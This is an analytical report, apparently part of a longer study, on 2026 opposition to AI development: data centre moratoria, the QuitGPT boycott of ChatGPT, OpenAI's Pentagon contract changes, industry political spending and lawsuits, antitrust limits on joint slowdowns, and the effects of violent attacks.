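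In April 2026 Oracle replaced the turbines in its plans with cleaner fuel cells, but these still needed gas from a new pipeline. The state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal officials began a full review of the route. SemiAnalysis moved its forecast for when the campus would first have power to 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. Opponents added to the delay at each step, but Oracle had also chosen a power supply that depended on permits that were hard to get.

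Project Jupiter may be unusual. Knuhtsen and colleagues think opposition rarely stops a large project that has secured its funding, though it can cause months of delay.

### Where blocked projects go

Large developers often hold land in several places, which makes it easier to abandon one site. Knuhtsen and colleagues say these developers increasingly withdraw before a vote, so that opponents elsewhere cannot point to a formal rejection. The developers then try a friendlier county, change the design, or choose old industrial land that needs fewer approvals.

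Moratoria have also mostly covered places where developers had little to lose. Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide pause, had less than five megawatts of data centres planned. SemiAnalysis was tracking no advanced projects in four Indiana counties that had adopted moratoria by April 2026.

Moves to other countries are much harder to document than moves within the United States. A national freeze would make moving abroad more attractive, because chips that American data centres had no room for could be installed in another country.

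Building a power plant on site lets a developer avoid a long wait for a grid connection, and it fits the White House pledge, under which companies are to supply their own power. But it does not avoid local opposition, because on-site plants often burn gas, and people in Pittsylvania County, Memphis and Doña Ana County objected to that. Developers that build these plants to keep a promise to protect electricity bills may therefore provoke more complaints about air pollution.

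Opposition could have a larger effect on later projects. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reports that most projects due in 2027 are already progressing, while those due in 2028 or later are more exposed to new rules. It names Texas and Georgia as high-risk states but does not say who made the assessment. The timing is plausible, because SemiAnalysis says more than four years can pass between buying land and opening a data centre. A site refused in 2026 might not have opened until 2030, so the capacity that opened in 2026 can't show how much future capacity the recent opposition will prevent.

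### How much time would less compute buy?

Some people support blocking data centres because they fear advanced AI, whatever they think about water or noise. They argue that developers need compute for almost any approach to AI, to train models and to run the experiments that make models more efficient, so any reduction in compute would give governments and safety researchers more time.

A rough calculation shows how much. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold each year. If opposition permanently took away a share f of it, OpenAI would reach any given level later by

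delay in years = log(1 ÷ (1 − f)) ÷ log(2.2)

Losing 10% would cause a delay of about seven weeks, and losing half would cause one of between ten and eleven months. The same loss causes a longer delay when growth is slower. Epoch AI expects growth to slow even without opposition, because each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it.

Critics of a construction freeze, many of whom also fear advanced AI, reply that existing data centres would keep running and software would keep improving. OpenAI's compute doubles about 1.1 times a year. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024, better software adds the equivalent of another 1.5 doublings a year. A year with no new compute would then still bring 1.5 of the usual 2.6 doublings, a loss of about five months of progress.

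The loss could be larger, because developers with less compute can run fewer experiments and may find fewer improvements. It could also be smaller, because builders would finish the data centres already under way and companies could put newer chips in old ones. Developers could also spend the freeze preparing sites and ordering chips, then catch up quickly afterwards.

### China and party politics

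A freeze in the United States alone would not bind China. The best Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so a five-month delay could erase most of the American lead. This probably overstates the danger, because American export controls still limit China's compute and some Chinese developers have reportedly trained on American models' answers. If American models improved more slowly, those developers would have less to copy. But a freeze could give Chinese developers time to catch up, including those that release models anyone can download and modify.

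Supporters see a national freeze as a possible first step towards an international agreement, because governments can verify limits on large buildings more easily than limits on software. SemiAnalysis's use of satellite images supports this argument. But such images can't show which chips a building contains or what the chips are doing, and smugglers have moved large numbers of chips across borders.

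Critics also fear that a freeze would tie AI safety to one party, and that Republicans would then dismiss later safety rules as left-wing environmentalism. Klaus and MacCarthy point out that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, both on the left, proposed their federal moratorium explicitly to pause "the development of AI". Local opposition has not followed party lines so far. Texas's Republican governor ordered a pause on grid connections, and senators from both parties have proposed protections for ratepayers. But politicians in both parties can worry about electricity bills without supporting limits on AI.

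Gallup found that only 14% of people who opposed data centres gave negative views of AI as a reason. Many of the others might stop objecting if developers built quiet data centres that used little water. People who want to limit compute, and who hope that public anger over data centres will grow into support for limits on AI itself, would then lose most of their allies.

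## The ChatGPT boycott of 2026

Chatbot subscribers can cancel in a minute, without waiting for a court or council to act. QuitGPT, a campaign against OpenAI's ChatGPT, was the best-known attempt to use such cancellations to pressure a frontier developer. OpenAI changed a military contract at the height of the boycott, but its number of paying subscribers roughly doubled between February and September 2026.

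### From political donations to the Pentagon

QuitGPT began in January 2026, after its organisers learned that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported about 17,000 early pledges. Supporters also objected that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was screening job applicants with similar AI, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*.

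On its website, QuitGPT argued that OpenAI was vulnerable because ChatGPT was losing market share and the company was losing far more than it earned. It hoped that making an example of OpenAI would make other chief executives think twice about working with Trump. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the whistleblower support group Psst.org, the organisers demanded that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds. They also demanded that the company refuse to let its AI be used for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

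The campaign grew much faster after 27 February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon hours after the government had punished Anthropic for refusing its terms. On 3 March about three dozen people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* found that the protesters were also worried about water, jobs, billionaires and human extinction. Most of them used AI regularly. Several already preferred Claude and had nothing to cancel, much like the animal rights activists who boycotted KFC but were not its customers.

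QuitGPT was still campaigning in June, when OpenAI was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. The campaign seems to have received little news coverage after that.

### Which numbers to trust

The most widely quoted figures are among the least informative. This table runs roughly from weak evidence to strong.

| Measure | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Actions" counted by the campaign | 700,000 in February, 1.5 million and then 2.5 million around early March, 4 million in June | Includes people who only shared a post |
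| Early pledges | About 17,000 | Nobody checked who had a subscription or cancelled it |
| Cancellations estimated by the organisers | More than 200,000 | Nobody outside the campaign has verified it |
| Apple's US app ranking, 28 February | Claude first, ChatGPT second | Reflects new downloads more than total use |
| US uninstalls of ChatGPT, 28 February | Up 295% in a day | Deleting an app does not cancel a subscription |
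| ChatGPT's daily US users, early March | 2% below the previous week | Mostly free users |
| ChatGPT's paying subscribers | 50 million in February, nearly 100 million by September | Cannot show how many more would have joined without the boycott |

The 1.5 million actions included cancellations, social media posts and sign-ups on the campaign's website, according to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal*. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* defined the 2.5 million similarly.

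The uninstall figure comes from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gave the percentage but not the number of people. If, hypothetically, 10,000 Americans had deleted the app on Friday, 39,500 would have done so on Saturday, still very few for an app with hundreds of millions of users. Daily US use fell 13% that Saturday, though part of the drop may have been the usual weekend dip. Global use rose 3% on Monday.

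Claude had also begun rising in the app rankings before the Pentagon dispute. It ranked 42nd before Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It then stayed in the top ten, so the dispute moved it up only the last few places.

Card payments are better evidence because they show what people bought. TechDaily's *Anthropic's Claude Gains Momentum Amid Feud with DOD* reports that the analysis firm Indagari, which tracks about 28 million American consumers, found that OpenAI was still gaining paying subscribers quickly after the uninstalls. 孙 (2026) reported in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* that OpenAI added about 22 million paying users in the third quarter.

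OpenAI had commercial trouble early in the year, but most of it had causes other than the boycott. Bloomberg's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses. ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market had already fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, according to Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*.

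### What cancellations cost OpenAI

ChatGPT's standard subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $25 billion at the end of February. The last column is based on four times the quarterly revenue reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

| Subscribers lost | Revenue lost in a year | Share of $25 billion | Share of $40 billion |
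|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | $4 million | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 200,000 | $48 million | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 million | $360 million | 1.4% | 0.9% |

The estimate in the last row is almost certainly far too high, because it is based on all 1.5 million "actions" being paying customers who left for a full year. Willison calculated in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that only about 5.6% of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying subscribers in February. If the 1.5 million had been typical users who all quit, about 83,000 of them would have had a subscription to cancel, and OpenAI would have lost $20 million a year.

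Free users make the loss smaller still, because OpenAI pays for the computing they use. Roughly,

net loss = $240 × P − k × F

where P is the number of paying users who leave, F is the number of free users who leave, and k is what a free user costs OpenAI in a year after any advertising income. If k is $12 (an invented figure), losing 83,000 paying users and 1,417,000 free ones costs about $20 million in subscriptions but saves $17 million, so OpenAI is only $3 million worse off.

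Free users still have value to OpenAI, since some will subscribe later and a large audience impresses investors. They also see advertisements, which by the end of August were bringing in $1 billion a year, slightly less than $1 per free weekly user. If that income eventually exceeds the cost of serving them, free users will be able to hurt OpenAI by leaving.

QuitGPT's hope of making a loss-making company collapse was unrealistic. Even $360 million a year is only $90 million a quarter, less than 1% of OpenAI's $10.9 billion operating loss in the third quarter. Investors cover that loss, and in November they were investing at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. To bring the company down, a boycott would have to scare off investors as well as reduce sales.

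### Easy to leave, hard to avoid

Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian who promoted QuitGPT, argues that boycotts succeed when they are narrow and easy. QuitGPT was narrow because it had one target, and easy because a boycotter could find a similar chatbot within minutes. People in a data strike, by contrast, get worse service. About one in five chatbot users already had more than one chatbot app.

ChatGPT subscribers who also paid for Claude were somewhat more likely to leave. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT in December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those without a Claude subscription were still paying for ChatGPT, compared with 72.5% of those who had both. Among those who had both, 24.7% ended up with only Claude and 5.0% with only ChatGPT. Subscribers to both may have left because they liked Claude better,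 so the difference doesn't measure the boycott's effect.

Easy switching also makes a boycott harder to sustain, because customers can return as soon as ChatGPT has a better model or a lower price. OpenAI regained momentum later in the year with both.

Business customers are much harder to recruit to a boycott than individual subscribers. They supplied about half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter, but large ones tend to sign year-long contracts, which an employee who dislikes OpenAI can't cancel. QuitGPT's organisers did try to reach institutions, and said 500 people at the University of Edinburgh had asked it to end a contract worth more than $1 million a year. Ending it would cost OpenAI as much as losing about 4,200 individual subscribers, so campaigns of this kind may be a better use of activists' time than collecting pledges.

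AI is also built into search engines, email, banking apps and phones, as Stacker's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out. Someone who deletes ChatGPT may still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Copilot, often without choosing to.

### The Pentagon agreement before and after

OpenAI published parts of its contract on 28 February and new wording on 2 March. The full contract is not public, so this comparison covers only what OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes or describes.

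| Subject | 28 February | 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes" | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, consistent with existing law | Adds that the models will not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" |
| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | The Pentagon "understands" the limit to cover deliberate tracking with such data |
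| The National Security Agency (NSA) and other military intelligence agencies | No published exclusion | Excluded without a new agreement, but OpenAI did not publish a clause |
| Autonomous weapons | The models may not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The models may not take over decisions that need human approval under the same rules | No change |
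| Domestic law enforcement | Only as existing law permits | No change |

The wording on purchased data was the most important improvement. The original terms would have left the Pentagon free to analyse location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The two sides had agreed the new wording when Axios reported this, but had not formally signed it.

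The new wording was still open to dispute. An agency can collect Americans' messages while targeting a foreigner and say it did not intend to watch Americans. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts at George Washington University, thought the amendment was an improvement but that the government could "drive a truck through" the word "intentionally". The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" might also mean that the clause forbids only what is already illegal. And a statement of what the Pentagon "understands" may be weaker than a prohibition.

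The limit on weapons depends partly on the Pentagon's own policy. OpenAI said the contract held the government to the laws and policies in force at the time, even if they changed later. In the published text, however, only the directive on autonomous weapons has a date that clearly fixes which version applies. OpenAI also argued that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons because the models would run in the cloud, not on the weapons. That obstacle would matter less for a weapon with a reliable connection.

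### Did the boycott cause the amendment?

OpenAI changed the terms within three days, almost certainly because of the reaction. Sam Altman, who had apologised for the deal, approached the Pentagon to rework it. It is harder to tell whose reaction mattered most.

The content of the amendment suggests that the legal critics prompted it, because it addressed their complaint about purchased data. According to TechRadar, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the original text had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways in which AI could make legal surveillance possible. QuitGPT's demands were broader, and the amendment did not meet those on donations and weapons.

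Pressure from employees was probably much of the reason OpenAI acted quickly. Altman explained the change to employees, some of whom had openly questioned the deal, before sharing the message publicly. In a leaked memo, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that OpenAI had accepted the original terms because it "cared about placating employees". Amodei was a competitor and later apologised for the memo's tone. But employees are harder to replace than subscribers, and they were signing an open letter at the time.

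The Decoder credited both the employees and the customers who left. OpenAI could see cancellations as they happened, so the boycott may have had some influence before anyone outside could measure it. The San Francisco protest can't have caused the amendment, because it took place the day after.

Google conceded nothing over its own Pentagon contract in April, and it apparently faced no customer boycott of similar size. This fits the view that angry customers influenced OpenAI, though Google also faced a weaker staff protest.

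The boycott probably helped by making the story bigger and more embarrassing, as Brayden King's research on publicity would suggest, but it was unlikely to have been enough alone. The concession was also easy to make. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", so the Pentagon could accept it without admitting that it had given anything up.

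### Reward or displacement

Anthropic gained customers from OpenAI's troubles. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that, according to Indagari's data, the number of consumers paying for Claude and the revenue from them both grew about 75% between January and mid-May. It also reports that growth continued after a spike in March. Claude's advertising and its popularity with programmers also contributed to the growth.

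In early March, ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's, so if even 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60%.

To people who objected to OpenAI's military terms, Claude's gains rewarded Anthropic for refusing them and might encourage other companies to refuse. But the gains were small compared with the billions of dollars Anthropic stood to lose from the government's measures. To replace $2 billion a year, it would have needed about 8.3 million new subscribers at $20 a month. After seeing Claude's gains, Google still signed its own Pentagon contract, with weaker limits on surveillance than OpenAI's.

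For people who wanted less military AI or slower development, the boycott mostly moved business from one AI company to another. The US military was already using Claude in its operations in Iran, and Anthropic could spend its new income on stronger models. QuitGPT also recommended Google's Gemini as an alternative, so some people who left ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon deal may have paid a company that soon accepted a worse Pentagon deal.

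### Gary Marcus's call to boycott all generative AI

A boycott of every developer would avoid that problem. On 9 September 2026 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called for one. He argued in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) that developers were knowingly taking enormous risks without public consent or a serious plan, and that the US government was too close to them to act. He cited Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had publicly put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

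Marcus considers extinction unlikely but fears engineered diseases, attacks on infrastructure, and wars started or worsened by AI-generated disinformation. The boycott aims to make developers pause building, or at least deploying, AI that people cannot trust to follow instructions, and Marcus would end it once they had solved that problem. Such a pause is a level 5 demand, far beyond anything QuitGPT asked for.

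It is also much harder for customers to meet. They can't switch to a rival chatbot, so they have to give up something many of them use every day, and they can't fully avoid AI inside other products. Some people who work on reducing AI risks object that they would lose a useful tool while costing developers almost nothing. The demand also has no obvious end point, because there is no agreed way to show that an AI system is trustworthy. A company has less reason to concede if it can't tell what would end the pressure.

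Marcus expected critics to ask about China, and answered that the United States should make a deal with it. Such a deal would meet the objection, but customers can't negotiate one, and American subscribers have no leverage over Chinese developers. Marcus would have preferred government action and described a boycott as a last resort.

There is no sign so far that the call reduced sales, and OpenAI's pause in training 16 days later apparently had a different cause.

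## How companies and their allies pushed back, 2024–2026

Pressure can provoke resistance as well as concessions. Google and Microsoft fired protesting employees, and China answered American chip controls by restricting rare earths. AI companies, data centre developers and their political allies have also spent heavily on elections, tried to cancel state laws, sued towns and demanded critics' private messages. These responses took up campaigners' time and money, but few clearly left them worse off than if they had never campaigned.

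### $79 million for the midterms

Leading the Future started in August 2025 as a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. The network's founders copied the method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that spent $40 million in 2024 to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, according to The Argument.

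A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit in February 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the donation on elections, but that Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on contests for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The table shows the most expensive contest and some of the others.

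| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| Texas House seat, Republican primary | $372,000 for Chris Gober | | Gober won |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, with an allied committee | | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | | Flint lost |
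| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

The Texas figure, from The Texas Tribune (2026), covers only one advertisement. Estimates for New York also differ, and Fortune (2026) put spending in favour of Bores at $19 million.

Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the largest models. The attack on him kept one supporter of regulation out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, pledged to pursue the same AI agenda. According to an article reposted by Encode AI, a campaign group, Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future should perhaps have supported Bores, because Lasher also favoured a data centre moratorium. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported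 Encode's claim that Bores had polled in single digits before the attacks. Encode had an interest in saying so, but the advertisements certainly made Bores better known.

After that, Leading the Future became more cautious. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and ended with just over $20 million unspent. Among close races, it spent the most on supporting Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

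Graham's defeat doesn't prove that the money backfired. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and many Republicans without AI money also lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of the Democratic gains to anger over data centres, but that effect is hard to separate from the ordinary swing against a president's party.

Win rates are no better as a guide, because a committee can raise its rate by giving small sums to people who would have won anyway. Fairshake said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that its backed candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

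A large election fund may have more effect on legislators it never attacks than on its targets. Some may quietly drop a safety bill for fear of advertisements against them, and the midterm results can't show how often this happened. But Leading the Future's record in 2026 gives legislators less reason to be afraid in future.

### Attempts to cancel state laws

A single federal law could undo years of campaigning in state legislatures. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that part. Supporters tried again with the annual defence bill that autumn and failed.

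On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some of their federal broadband money. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the largest American business lobby, praised the order but asked Congress to make a national policy permanent. That request mattered because a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The order also told officials to leave child safety and most rules on data centre construction out of the national law they were to draft, so even a successful override of state laws might have left local zoning rules in place.

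New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, but only after negotiating weaker terms. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Industry lobbying very probably contributed, and the weaker terms were a clearer loss for campaigners than anything the task force had achieved by then. In Utah, a lawmaker won a primary in June 2026 after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI bill, Axios reported.

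The two election networks disagree about federal override of state laws less than their advertisements suggest. According to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, both accept some safeguards, and they are not completely opposed even on a single national standard. Public First mainly objects to freezing state laws without adequate federal protection. OpenAI has also begun to support stricter state measures and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models. Campaigners have therefore kept most of what they won in the states, and the argument is now about what a national law would contain.

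### Suing the towns that refuse

Developers across the United States have sued cities and counties in federal court, saying that data center moratoria violate their right to due process (Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*). Such a claim usually requires a property right that the government has taken away unfairly. Developers with a valid permit may have such a right, but those who have only applied for one often do not. In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed a challenge to a moratorium partly because the developer was inconsistent about what kind of property interest it had (Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). The judge dismissed the case without prejudice, so the developer can refile.

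A 2002 US Supreme Court ruling also helps defend temporary bans. It held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Permanent bans are riskier in some states. Michigan law, for example, restricts zoning that completely excludes a land use for which there is a demonstrated need.

Developers filed two more suits in August 2026. *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium* (Allnutt, 2026) describes a challenge to a one-year pause in Gibraltar, Michigan, where the developers want to build a 100-megawatt data centre on an old steelworks site. In Pennsylvania, the developer Brian O'Neill sued Upper Merion Township for more time on applications that a court had put on hold, according to 6abc's *Developer sues Upper Merion Twp. as court halts action* (2026).

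A developer can overcome a local refusal by suing a town that can't afford to fight the case. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data centre meant for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued within days. The township, which has fewer than 3,000 residents, settled the next month, allowing construction to begin. In return it got about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and community projects, along with limits on noise and water use.

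The formula from the first section works against a small town here. Suppose a township with an annual budget of $1.5 million would have to spend $1 million to defend a lawsuit (invented figures). That amount is negligible to the developer of a $16 billion project. The residents did not get their main demand, but they were probably no worse off than if nobody had objected, since the developer might then have offered less. Other towns could still conclude from the settlement that refusing is expensive.

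### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

In 2025 OpenAI used Elon Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from at least seven non-profits, most of which had criticised its restructuring. The company suspected that Musk was funding or coordinating some of them. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, said a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home during dinner one day in August. OpenAI wanted his private messages about its restructuring and about SB 53, a California safety bill that Encode supported.

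OpenAI had some grounds for subpoenaing Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring. A party to a lawsuit can seek evidence from outsiders. That justification is much weaker for requesting messages about a bill unrelated to Musk's claims. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

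Calvin said Encode refused to hand over the documents and OpenAI did not pursue the matter. California's governor signed SB 53 in September. Encode got more attention and kept campaigning, so the subpoena did it little visible harm. The Midas Project, a much smaller watchdog, may have suffered more. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said insurers refused to cover it after the subpoenas. Campaigners had once caused a similar problem for Huntingdon Life Sciences.

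### Is the opposition foreign-run?

Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", and some supporters of data centres suspect that China is behind the local campaigns. China would benefit if the United States built data centres more slowly, and there is a precedent for foreign interference in similar disputes. In 2018 a congressional committee reported that a Russian propaganda company had published more than 9,000 social media posts about American energy between 2015 and 2017, including some against pipelines. Some national environmental groups also accept money from foreign donors.

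None of this shows that foreigners run the opposition. A foreign account can spread a complaint that residents already have, and a grant doesn't prove that the donor controls the group. The industry also takes foreign money. SoftBank and an Abu Dhabi fund are among Stargate's main investors. The strongest evidence against the claim is how opponents win: named residents speak at public hearings, elected councillors vote, and registered voters decided the November ballot measures. Foreign posts might have influenced some voters, but a foreign government would have struggled to organise them in ten states without leaving much clearer traces.

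### When an agreement to slow down may be illegal

American antitrust law is a further problem for campaigners who want slower AI development. Its main statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade (Section 1). A company can slow down by itself, but an agreement with its rivals to do so may be illegal, even if everyone means well.

On 18 September 2026, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of other American subscribers. They argue that the companies agreed to slow development, which would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Most of their evidence dates from 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a joint slowdown and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google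 DeepMind publicly agreed with it. They also cite the July letter from AI employees. They do not object to companies lobbying for regulation or to a company slowing down alone.

The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Four executives can share an opinion in public without promising each other anything, and courts usually require more evidence than similar behaviour. Damages would also be hard to prove, since Anthropic was reportedly speeding up in November. But a successful antitrust plaintiff receives three times the proven loss. If a year-long slowdown made subscriptions worth $1 a month less to 20 million Americans (invented figures), it could cost the companies $720 million.

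The law matters because a joint concession costs a company much less than a lone one. Suppose slowing down would cost a developer $20 billion in lost business if it acted alone, but only $5 billion if its rivals slowed down too. Public pressure that threatened an $8 billion loss could then win a joint slowdown but not a lone one. During the sit-ins of 1960, some store managers were likewise afraid to desegregate their lunch counters alone.

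Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting. By November companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies seeking regulation and an exemption at the same time were sincere (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that other senators had secured a narrow one in the defence bill earlier in the year.

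Most antitrust experts who answered a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption from antitrust law but wanted guidance. The Justice Department, for example, can review a specific plan in advance and say whether it intends to object. One expert pointed to a 1978 Supreme Court case in which engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, claiming that low prices led to unsafe work. The court refused to weigh safety against the harm to competition. That ruling counts against a simple pact to build more slowly, but less strongly against shared safety tests or standards. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

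Critics of the companies also distrust the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. Campaigners can avoid the problem by asking for a law that binds every developer, since companies may lawfully lobby for one and must obey it if it passes. The suit has probably not set campaigners back much so far, but any company that doesn't want to slow down can now use it as a respectable excuse.

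### Attacks and their effects

In April 2026 someone attacked the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Later that week a man attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old suspect in the Altman case, and prosecutors charged him under existing laws. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the training of the most powerful models, condemned the attack, but the suspect had joined its online forum, so opponents could associate the group with a crime it had not supported.

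Local opposition to data centres did not visibly weaken before the November ballot measures. But no study has isolated the effect of the attacks, and opposition might have grown faster without them. There were also two attacks, far fewer than the number of crimes that preceded the stricter British and American laws on animal rights campaigns.

Research on other movements suggests that protest can either win support or provoke a backlash. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near non-violent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6–2.5%. To estimate the effect of violence, Wasow used rainfall after Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968. Rain kept people indoors and made riots less likely, but had no other obvious connection with how people voted that November. Violent protests seem to have moved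 white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5–7.9%, perhaps enough to decide the presidential election.

Voters don't always react that way. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) compared ballots in Los Angeles before and after the 1992 riot and found that support for spending on public schools had risen. Local voters may have read the riot as a sign of real grievances.

A movement can also benefit if the public sees the violent group as separate. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. Support for the moderates rose when the radicals used tactics such as violence or property destruction, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands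 alone did not have this effect. In an experiment published in 2018, the same researchers found that violence by anti-racist protesters reduced support for them and increased support for the white nationalists they opposed.

These experiments measured people's opinions immediately after they read a short text, not what governments or companies did. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) studied the outcomes of about 100 mass non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments. Armed groups fighting for the same cause did not reliably help or harm a campaign directly, but they tended to reduce participation. Losing participants is probably the greater danger for opponents of data centres, who depend on ordinary residents being willing to attend council meetings.
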